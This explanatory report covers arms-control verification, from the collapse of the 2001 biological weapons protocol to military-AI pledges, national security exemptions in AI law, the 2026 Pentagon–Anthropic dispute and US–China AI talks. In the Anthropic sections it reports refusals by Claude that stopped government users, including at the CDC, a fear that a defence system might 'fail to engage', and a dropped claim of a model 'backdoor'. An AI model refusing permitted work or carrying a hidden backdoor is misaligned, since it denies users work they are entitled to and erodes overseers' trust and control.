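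On 25 July 2001, after six and a half years of talks, Ambassador Donald Mahley announced that the United States would not accept the draft, even with changes. He said the draft would not improve verification, would do little to deter cheating, and would put national security and business secrets at risk (Mahley, 2001, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*). The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would visit a random selection of those. Most visits would go to countries that were unlikely to be making weapons, because those countries had most of the industry.

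A rough calculation supports his view that random visits are weak. In 1998 Sweden proposed 50 a year. Suppose members declared 1,000 sites, and an inspector who visited a cheater's site detected the cheating one time in five. A cheater at a declared site would then have a 1 percent chance of being caught each year, or about 10 percent over ten years. This is far below the one-in-three chance that was enough to deter cheating in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, and a cheater who used an undeclared site would avoid random visits altogether.

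Visits could still help if they drove a cheater out of a convenient vaccine plant. It would have to build a secret one, which would cost more and which spies might notice. The protocol's members could then request an investigation of it. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley agreed that investigating suspicious sites could have some value, though he did not think investigations would be effective under this draft.

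The United States was the only country at the talks to oppose the draft, according to an official whom Whitehair and Brugger cite in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. European governments also thought the draft had flaws, but believed it would do more good than harm. Some Americans agreed. An Arms Control Association article had warned that rejecting the draft would be a "stunning mistake", and James Leonard, a former American disarmament ambassador, told Congress that completing it would improve the country's security. The chairman decided that it made no sense to continue the talks without a country that had one of the world's largest biotechnology industries.

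One passage of Mahley's statement shows how a government can trust itself with an exception. He conceded that some of the conditions Washington needed for Senate approval could in theory allow abuse, but he said that the United States did not abuse them and that any objective observer would see it if others did. Russia's conduct in the trilateral talks makes it doubtful that observers could tell, because an honest government might have made the same demands as Russia.

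### Whether the drug companies were to blame

Many people suspected that the drug industry had killed the protocol. In February 1994 Russian officials had made one of the return visits allowed by the trilateral agreement, to a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department organised the visit badly, and drug companies became warier of international inspections.

Their trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), supported a protocol in principle but wanted a weak one. It accepted challenge inspections only if three-quarters of the governing council voted for them, and it opposed routine visits. It also wanted the inspected company to have the final say over what was secret. These demands made the proposed inspections less likely to catch violators, which gave officials another reason to call the inspections useless.

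The companies did accept some inspections, however. In August 2000, members of PhRMA's committee on the subject and scientists from the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues). Both groups supported annual declarations and challenge investigations, and agreed that managed access should apply to every visit. They disagreed about routine visits, which the scientists considered essential.

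Mahley denied that lobbying had decided the matter. He said government agencies had weighed the draft's security benefits against its drawbacks, and that the burden on drug companies was only one factor. He was defending a decision he had just announced, so his word alone isn't proof, but he was right that the industry had not publicly opposed every possible agreement.

Inspections might also have exposed secret Defense Department and CIA research on defending against germ weapons. Mahley said openly that the United States had more at stake than any other country in the talks because its biodefence programme was the largest.

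The change of president in January 2001 probably mattered too. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. In September 2000 Susan Koch, a senior Defense Department official, told the House committee that a protocol could strengthen confidence in the ban and that the American negotiating position adequately protected military secrets. She was describing the protocol Washington hoped to get, not the final draft, and Mahley had raised many of the same objections under Clinton. But officials who knew these objections well were still trying to finish the agreement a year before their successors abandoned it.

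The government therefore bears most of the responsibility. Any industry will try to avoid costly inspections, and officials have to decide whether the public benefit is worth the cost. They also handled the drug companies worse than the chemical companies. According to Tucker, the White House largely shut PhRMA out while working out its position, and the two sides came to distrust each other. Earlier consultation might have won more support, but a microbe would still have been harder to hide from inspectors than a catalyst.

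Trial inspections could have shown whether the companies' fears were justified. The Pentagon held one at a vaccine plant in October 1995, and Congress ordered more in 1999. In a 2004 CSIS report, American industry experts were still drawing up detailed plans for such trials, three years after the government rejected the protocol. An earlier group of industry experts had challenged the common view that nobody could monitor the biological weapons ban effectively without exposing trade or defence secrets.

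### Checking the biological ban in 2026

The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. At a conference of its members in late 2001, the United States proposed ending the mandate of the group that had negotiated the protocol. The following September, American officials threatened to publicly name suspected violators if the members discussed verification at their next meeting, Tucker reports. The members returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group on compliance and verification (Dando and Whitby, 2025).

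In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not explain how the system would work or what information it would use.

AI could plausibly help with some of this work. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found from plant records that Iraq could not account for 17 tons of imported material for growing bacteria, strong evidence of a weapons programme. Software could look for similar gaps in the trade and production records of many countries at once, and update a list of sites that Mahley thought impossible to keep current. This might make it easier to decide where to send inspectors.

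However, the software would need records from drug and biotechnology companies, which might be as reluctant to hand them over as they were to admit visitors. UN inspectors could demand Iraq's records because Iraq had lost a war. A government running a secret programme would presumably leave it out of the data or disguise it as vaccine research. Other countries would want to know who built the system and whether Washington could see what it collected. If the United States kept its own companies' data at home, other countries could cite the American rule on chemical samples and do the same.

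## Military AI pledges and the exemptions governments write for themselves

Congress wrote exceptions to a binding treaty that had inspectors. No similar treaty exists for military AI, which includes systems for sorting intelligence, advising commanders and running the payroll as well as weapons. Since 2023 many governments have endorsed pledges to use military AI responsibly, but none of these pledges is legally binding. Where governments have made binding rules on AI, they have added national security exemptions, which free their own military or intelligence work from the rules.

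### The three summits

The Netherlands and South Korea launched a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At REAIM (2023), in The Hague, governments agreed mainly that they had much to learn. Their "Call to Action" said that people should remain responsible for decisions made with AI and invited states to write national strategies. It also recognised a tension that has run through the talks ever since: an army that adopts AI too slowly may be at a disadvantage, but adopting it before testing it properly may cause accidental harm.

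In the "Blueprint for Action" from REAIM (2024), governments meeting in Seoul agreed that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people should keep control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. They also stressed that none of this should hamper AI research.

At the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, governments tried to put the principles into practice. The summit's "Pathways to Action" (REAIM, 2026) invites them to consider assessing risks before they deploy a system, to test it for defined uses, to keep audit trails and to put a named official in charge. Governments may also share information about their policies and legal reviews, and explore visits to one another's facilities, but only voluntarily and where this is "consistent with national security". The document omits the earlier sentence on nuclear weapons.

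| Summit | Text | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 or more than 60, depending on the count | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 at the close, 45 on a later list | No | No |

Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* gives the lower figure for 2023, and Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* gives the higher one. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs gave the figure for Seoul. In A Coruña, 85 countries attended and 35 signed at the close. Three weeks later the number was 40, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies. The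 Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45.

RSIS finds the loss of the nuclear commitment unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution on AI and nuclear weapons. But the United States had accepted the Seoul sentence a year earlier. China had not, but it agreed to much the same principle two months later in an understanding between the two countries' presidents. So at least some nuclear powers will accept the idea when the wording is mild and they choose the setting.

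### Whether this was a prisoner's dilemma

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did (Waldersee, 2026, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

Brekelmans's description fits a trust dilemma at least as well as a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, the Netherlands would do better by racing even if it knew that Russia and China were holding back. Brekelmans did not claim this, but said that their speed made it more urgent both to develop AI and to keep working on its responsible use. Governments in a trust dilemma also fear being the only one to hold back, and a government that helped found the summits and signed the latest text probably does prefer mutual restraint.

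However, neither dilemma explains very well who signed. Nobody checks whether a government keeps the pledge, so a government that meant to ignore it could have signed anyway, as the Soviet Union did with the biological weapons ban. Ukraine signed, although it is at war with Russia and has more to lose from falling behind than almost any other country.

Much of the text also covers measures that an army should want whatever its rivals do, since untested weapons and soldiers who don't understand them endanger their own side. The dilemma applies to restraints that slow an army down, such as having a person approve each strike when the enemy's weapons need no approval. The text is vaguest on these restraints, and its only standard is that human involvement "should be appropriate" to the circumstances.

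It is a little puzzling that half the countries in the room turned down a pledge that was not legally binding. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies even without a legal obligation. This makes sense if they expected their own parliaments, lawyers or allies to hold them to what they signed, because it is easier to hold a minister to a specific pledge, such as keeping audit trails, than to a general pledge to be responsible.

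Several delegates gave Waldersee a different explanation: tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions European concern in the preceding weeks that the United States might annex Greenland. Poland and the three Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, are missing from the Spanish list, and they may have been reluctant to act before the United States did. They may equally have not wanted limits on their weapons because they are close to Russia, though Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, did sign. So did Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Strained relations may have led some American allies not to sign, but they can't explain why China stayed out, as it had in Seoul. In 2023 China had recommended working through the UN instead.

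The American refusal to sign probably had more to do with a change of policy in Washington. On 9 January, four weeks before the summit, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that included the line "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" in a passage on "Responsible AI", the subject of the summit. A government with that view could refuse to sign without suspecting anyone of cheating.

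There may not be a fourth REAIM summit. The UN General Assembly has started its own talks on military AI, at the urging of the Dutch and South Koreans themselves, and UNIDIR (2026) reported its director's view that REAIM was "at an inflection point".

### The American declaration of 2023

The United States had earlier written its own pledge, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it presented at the Hague summit. By March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use* (2024). The signatories promise ten measures, including legal reviews, training, rigorous testing, senior officials' oversight of the most consequential systems, and safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

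The Political Declaration is more demanding than the Call to Action, since governments say that they will implement its measures rather than that they see a need for them, but it is no easier to check. Under one measure, a country's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to audit how its military AI was developed. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in their commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, that this measure is not meant to allow audits by anyone outside the country's own defence establishment. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration. Steene and Jenks also point out that the measure on senior oversight covers the development and deployment of AI systems but not their use.

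Signatories also promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done. Outsiders can see whether a government has endorsed the declaration and published anything, but not whether anyone tested a particular targeting system or whether it passed. In a trust dilemma, information helps if a government planning to cheat would find it hard to fake. But each government decides what is appropriate to release, and one that planned to cheat could still publish an excellent policy document.

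The declaration can still do some good among countries that already trust one another, by giving their armed forces common standards and a reason to compare methods. At their first meeting, in March 2024, the signatories planned three working groups. Steene and Jenks fairly call the declaration "only a first step", but the government that launched it declined to take the next step in A Coruña.

### What the exemptions leave out

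The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and requires testing, documentation and human oversight for others that it classes as high-risk. Article 2 excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor. Because of the word "exclusively", a company that sells the same dual-use system to hospitals and to an army must follow the Act when it puts the system on the market. The Act does not cover the army's use of it.

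The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is legally binding on the states that join, but "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." It is slightly stricter on national security. A member "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to work that protects its national security interests, on the understanding that the work respects international law and the country's democratic institutions.

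The treaty is also loose about private companies. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, governments need only "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and each can choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". Companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models, so two governments could both comply with the treaty while treating those companies quite differently.

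Part of the case for these exemptions is that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe could simply have decided to regulate armies. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence from its remit. The AI Act adds that international law, including the laws of war, is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The other part is that oversight could expose military secrets. A regulator who examined a missile's targeting software would learn what could fool it, and any leak would help an enemy. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, except that here the inspector works for the government's own side.

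The case against these exemptions is that they cover the uses most likely to kill people or to let a state spy on them. The AI Act protects a job applicant whom a hiring program unfairly rejects, but not someone whom a targeting program wrongly picks out. Governments also have a lot of say over what counts as national security. Police who scan faces in a crowd have to obey the Act, while an intelligence service using the same software for national security does not. The EU's highest court set a limit in 2020, when it ruled in a case about phone and internet records that a government can't escape EU law just by invoking national security. But people can't challenge a practice in court until they learn of it, and exempt systems don't have to be disclosed to the Act's regulators.

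The arguments about authority and secrecy are good reasons to keep a civilian regulator in Brussels away from missile software, but weaker reasons to have no outside check at all. A national parliament has the authority that the EU lacks, and officials with security clearance could examine secret systems without publishing what they found. Like the American president's power to refuse a chemical inspection, the exemptions cover far more than the secrets that justify them. They also make it harder for governments to trust one another, because rivals learn nothing about a country's army from its compliance with the AI Act.

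### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government also refused limits from one of its own suppliers, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

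Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department worked under these terms without treating them as a security risk. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions without human involvement. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

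Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but gave it three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat implied that the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential to it.

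Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a possible contract and said he thought they were "very close".

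The department's best argument is that wartime decisions belong with elected officials, who, unlike Amodei, answer to voters for how the armed forces behave. According to Michael, Anthropic's negotiators said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Few commanders would accept that. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, similarly objects to a supplier of critical systems keeping control over lawful military uses.

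But the department also said it didn't want to do either of the things Anthropic had ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the limits would barely have constrained it. Fear of rivals can't explain the whole refusal either. China might gain if America alone gave up autonomous weapons, but it would gain nothing from a promise not to spy on Americans. Hegseth said he objected to a company holding "any veto power" over the department, and this seems to have mattered more than what the limits covered.

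Neither Anthropic nor the department could check on the other. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract. The company could not see the department's prompts or how the department used Claude, so it would have learned of a violation only if someone told it. The department said it could not be sure what Anthropic had trained into the model. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models were too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like a piece of hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That argument applies to every supplier, which makes it awkward for a military that wants to use such models for every lawful purpose.

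A supplier's limits bind a government only when it can't buy something equally good elsewhere. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #166*, Google later signed a contract for all lawful uses and agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of the deal, thinks Google gave way without being under any pressure. If his account is right, Anthropic's refusal kept its own model out of the two disputed uses but did not stop the department from pursuing them.

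### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws against it. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticising official policy, had denied it a fair process, and had no evidence that the company would sabotage anything. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model through a "backdoor". Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not bar the company from all federal work and from doing business with every defence contractor.

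The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result on the other law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had built restrictions into Claude through training, and that some had stopped government users from completing tasks. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress had foreign saboteurs in mind and that under this ruling a contractor had to accept the secretary's demands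 or risk being named a national security threat.

The judges disagreed partly about how much testing can reveal. Lin stressed that the department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and that a deployed model doesn't change. The one known case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. The majority in Washington was less reassured. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her worry is reasonable, since tests can miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions, which are common in war. But a contract that allowed all lawful uses would not have made the model easier to understand.

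Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the judges would probably rehear the case, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the judges overturn the September decision, the Department of War can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

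## Talks on AI between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

The American government was discussing limits on military AI with China while it was refusing limits from one of its own suppliers. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, and their presidents discussed AI at three meetings in 2026. So far the talks have produced a dialogue, a plan for an emergency line and two understandings about keeping people in charge of weapons. None of these limits how capable an AI system either country may build.

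| When and where | What the two sides agreed | What it limits | Whether anyone could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing; officials exchanged views | Nothing | There is nothing to check |
| November 2024, presidents' meeting | People should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Automatic nuclear launch | Not without access to nuclear command systems |
| May 2026, Beijing | To hold a dialogue between the governments | Nothing | Yes, by seeing whether they meet |
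| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Nothing | Only whether the dialogue and channel exist |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to the American treasury secretary, no major military operation without a person involved | Fully autonomous major operations | No, and there is no published text to check against |

### From Geneva to Beijing

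The Geneva meeting dealt with military uses of AI. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame its failure on who attended. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

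That November, President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the clearest limit on AI the two countries have accepted, but it probably required neither to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his own restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it a good idea for his own reasons, and the diplomats only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

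Nuclear command systems are highly secret, but neither side needs inspectors for a rule that the other would follow anyway. The statement covers only the final decision, however, so a president could still order a launch because an AI system had falsely detected incoming missiles. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic, and would like the two countries to agree on red lines and more detailed controls. His views appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from a newsletter on AI safety in China.

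The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. When President Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's confirmation of the agreement.

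Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American spokesman on the talks, described the purpose as a "protocol" to keep such models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This was an easy place to start because both governments want to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and neither has to hold back its own work to do so. Bessent said that talks could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

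### The September texts

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September. They agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an "incident line", and to discuss later which dangers, such as uncontrollable AI agents or hackers, mattered most (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published what the two leaders had agreed.

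The American and Chinese versions are nearly identical on AI. Each announces a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence" and has the next exchange due "by November 2026". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses the term AI and puts the exchange "in November 2026".

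The White House wrote that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is trivial, but it is a bad sign for a treaty, which would have to define much harder words, such as "autonomous" and "incident".

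Neither version requires either government to tell the other anything in particular. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. Trump also did not present the agreement as a restraint. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

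Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports a statement by China's commerce ministry that Bessent and He had set up the dialogue under the two countries' trade talks, which they also lead, and had already held its first session. Trade talks are held regularly and matter to both presidents, so this may have been the quickest way to get officials talking about AI. But it makes trade negotiators, whose job is to exchange concessions, responsible for AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised the governments to send technical experts and keep export controls off the agenda, partly to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

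### The Shenzhen understanding

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control at all times (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

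The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and reached an understanding on military AI. According to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, no written statement from the meeting includes it. It is also unclear whether the dialogue session both governments had promised for November took place separately from the summit.

In one interview, Bessent described the understanding in three ways that differ in meaning. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The broadest wording would require a person to take part each time a drone's software chose a target, while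 the narrowest would let a general order an offensive and leave every later choice to machines.

The narrow reading would change little, because the Pentagon had already said during its dispute with Anthropic that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, and it was building up its autonomous forces anyway. Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), an article for The Epoch Times. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. He supports the understanding, but warns that unless governments define which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure may come to rely on what the machine recommends. A commander who relied on the machine in this way would still be involved, but only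 slightly.

Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the race for better AI. That may be why the two presidents could reach it so easily, if they did. Leaders who want to stay in charge of their own armies have a reason to keep such a rule whatever their rivals do, as with the decision to use nuclear weapons. But under a rule that slowed AI development, each side would have to worry about falling behind.

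### What Americans suspect

David Sacks, one of Trump's main advisers on AI, argued against such a rule on Fox News, saying it would be impossible to verify whether China kept any promise about AI, unlike the Soviet Union's nuclear promises. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said. He added that China had "already rejected" slowing down the most advanced work. Both remarks appear in the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), published a week before Xi's visit.

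Sacks's comparison makes the nuclear case look easier than it was. In 1963, American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on how to check underground tests, and scientists then spent decades improving the methods. Sacks also goes too far in speaking of any promise, since each country would know whether the other had answered the emergency line. His argument is stronger for promises not to train a certain kind of model, because satellites can't show what a data centre is computing.

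In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, the National Institute for Public Policy paper that cites China's record on trade agreements, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) explain in more detail why checking would fail. An inspector can count missiles, but the same AI model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change an inspector could count. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude, largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They also consider computing time, talent and trained models impossible to inspect or cap.

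However, Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny China and its allies advanced chips, online access to those chips and the machines that make them. This would also require governments to know where chips are and who is using them. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement lets a lot through, but think better policies could keep the American advantage for up to ten years. If officials could track chips well enough to keep them from China, they could probably check at least part of an agreement. An agreement would still be harder in one respect, since the Chinese government would have to let others count the chips it already has.

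The paper also claims that "Beijing intends to cheat". It argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. This argument has some merit. The Soviet Union hid an enormous weapons programme for two decades, and a country with independent courts and newspapers would have found that harder. But the paper infers China's intentions from trade disputes, from its system of government and from what Germany and the Soviet Union did. This evidence is a reason to insist on checks, but it cannot show what Chinese leaders would do under an AI treaty that nobody has written. The American exceptions to the chemical weapons treaty show that a country can also weaken an agreement by legal means.

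Accusations of copying have made American officials more suspicious. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities in the spring of 2026 of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Much of the dispute concerns distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, people in Washington argued about whether Chinese firms had distilled American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. According to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), China's commerce ministry called such proposals double standards and "AI hegemonism".

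Copying breaks American companies' terms of use, and stealing a model would break the law, so a country that tolerates both might also break a treaty. The accusation also weakens Sacks's warning that a slowdown would "hand the whole ball game to China", because if Chinese companies depend heavily on American models, an American slowdown would leave them with less to copy.

### Whether China had already rejected a slowdown

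Sacks was probably referring to that week's argument over an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had called for AI companies to slow down for safety reasons and written that this would eventually require China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to slow China by keeping its restrictions on chip sales. On 14 September the Chinese foreign ministry responded that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance".

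This was a hostile reply to a plan that combined a slowdown with measures against China. In the remarks the Associated Press quotes, the ministry did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did. A social media account linked to Chinese state media came closer to answering, saying that Washington had to show that safety rules worked on its own companies before the two countries could have a serious discussion.

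Sacks still had some grounds for his claim. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that both Trump and the Chinese leadership at first criticised deliberately restricting AI development, though their language later softened. China had not offered to slow down, and the published results of the talks include no such offer. But Trump was not proposing a slowdown either, so China had no American offer to reject.

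Americans who oppose a deal also disagree about what China wants. Sacks said that Beijing had refused a slowdown, while Trump said after the September summit that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". Dodge and Hochberg write that China has a "strong preference" for arms control on AI because it is behind. All three could be right if China wants limits that only the United States would obey, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma. If China would stop when the United States did, the situation is a trust dilemma. Neither government has made an offer specific enough to help the other find out which dilemma it faces.

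### What the Chinese suspect

China officially supports international rules for AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep the technology under human control. The same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that after the September summit, a foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have the central role. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

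These Chinese positions are general enough that China could hold them while racing as fast as possible. They also come with a suspicion that Americans use safety as a pretext for holding China back. Global Times, a state newspaper, called Amodei's essay "packed with containment provisions targeting China". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai supports cooperation on serious risks, but she warned in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. She also said AI security should not become "an all-purpose justification" for restricting civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange.

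China has some reason to suspect that American safety proposals are meant to weaken its AI industry. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants the talks to aim for safety agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development, along with "modest constraints" on American AI. They disagree with him and warn that China would see pressure to give up its open models as an indirect way to weaken its industry. An American official who is worried about open models might make the same request as one who wants to hurt Chinese companies. The Americans had a similar problem with Russia in the 1990s, when they could not tell a real concern for secrecy from an excuse.

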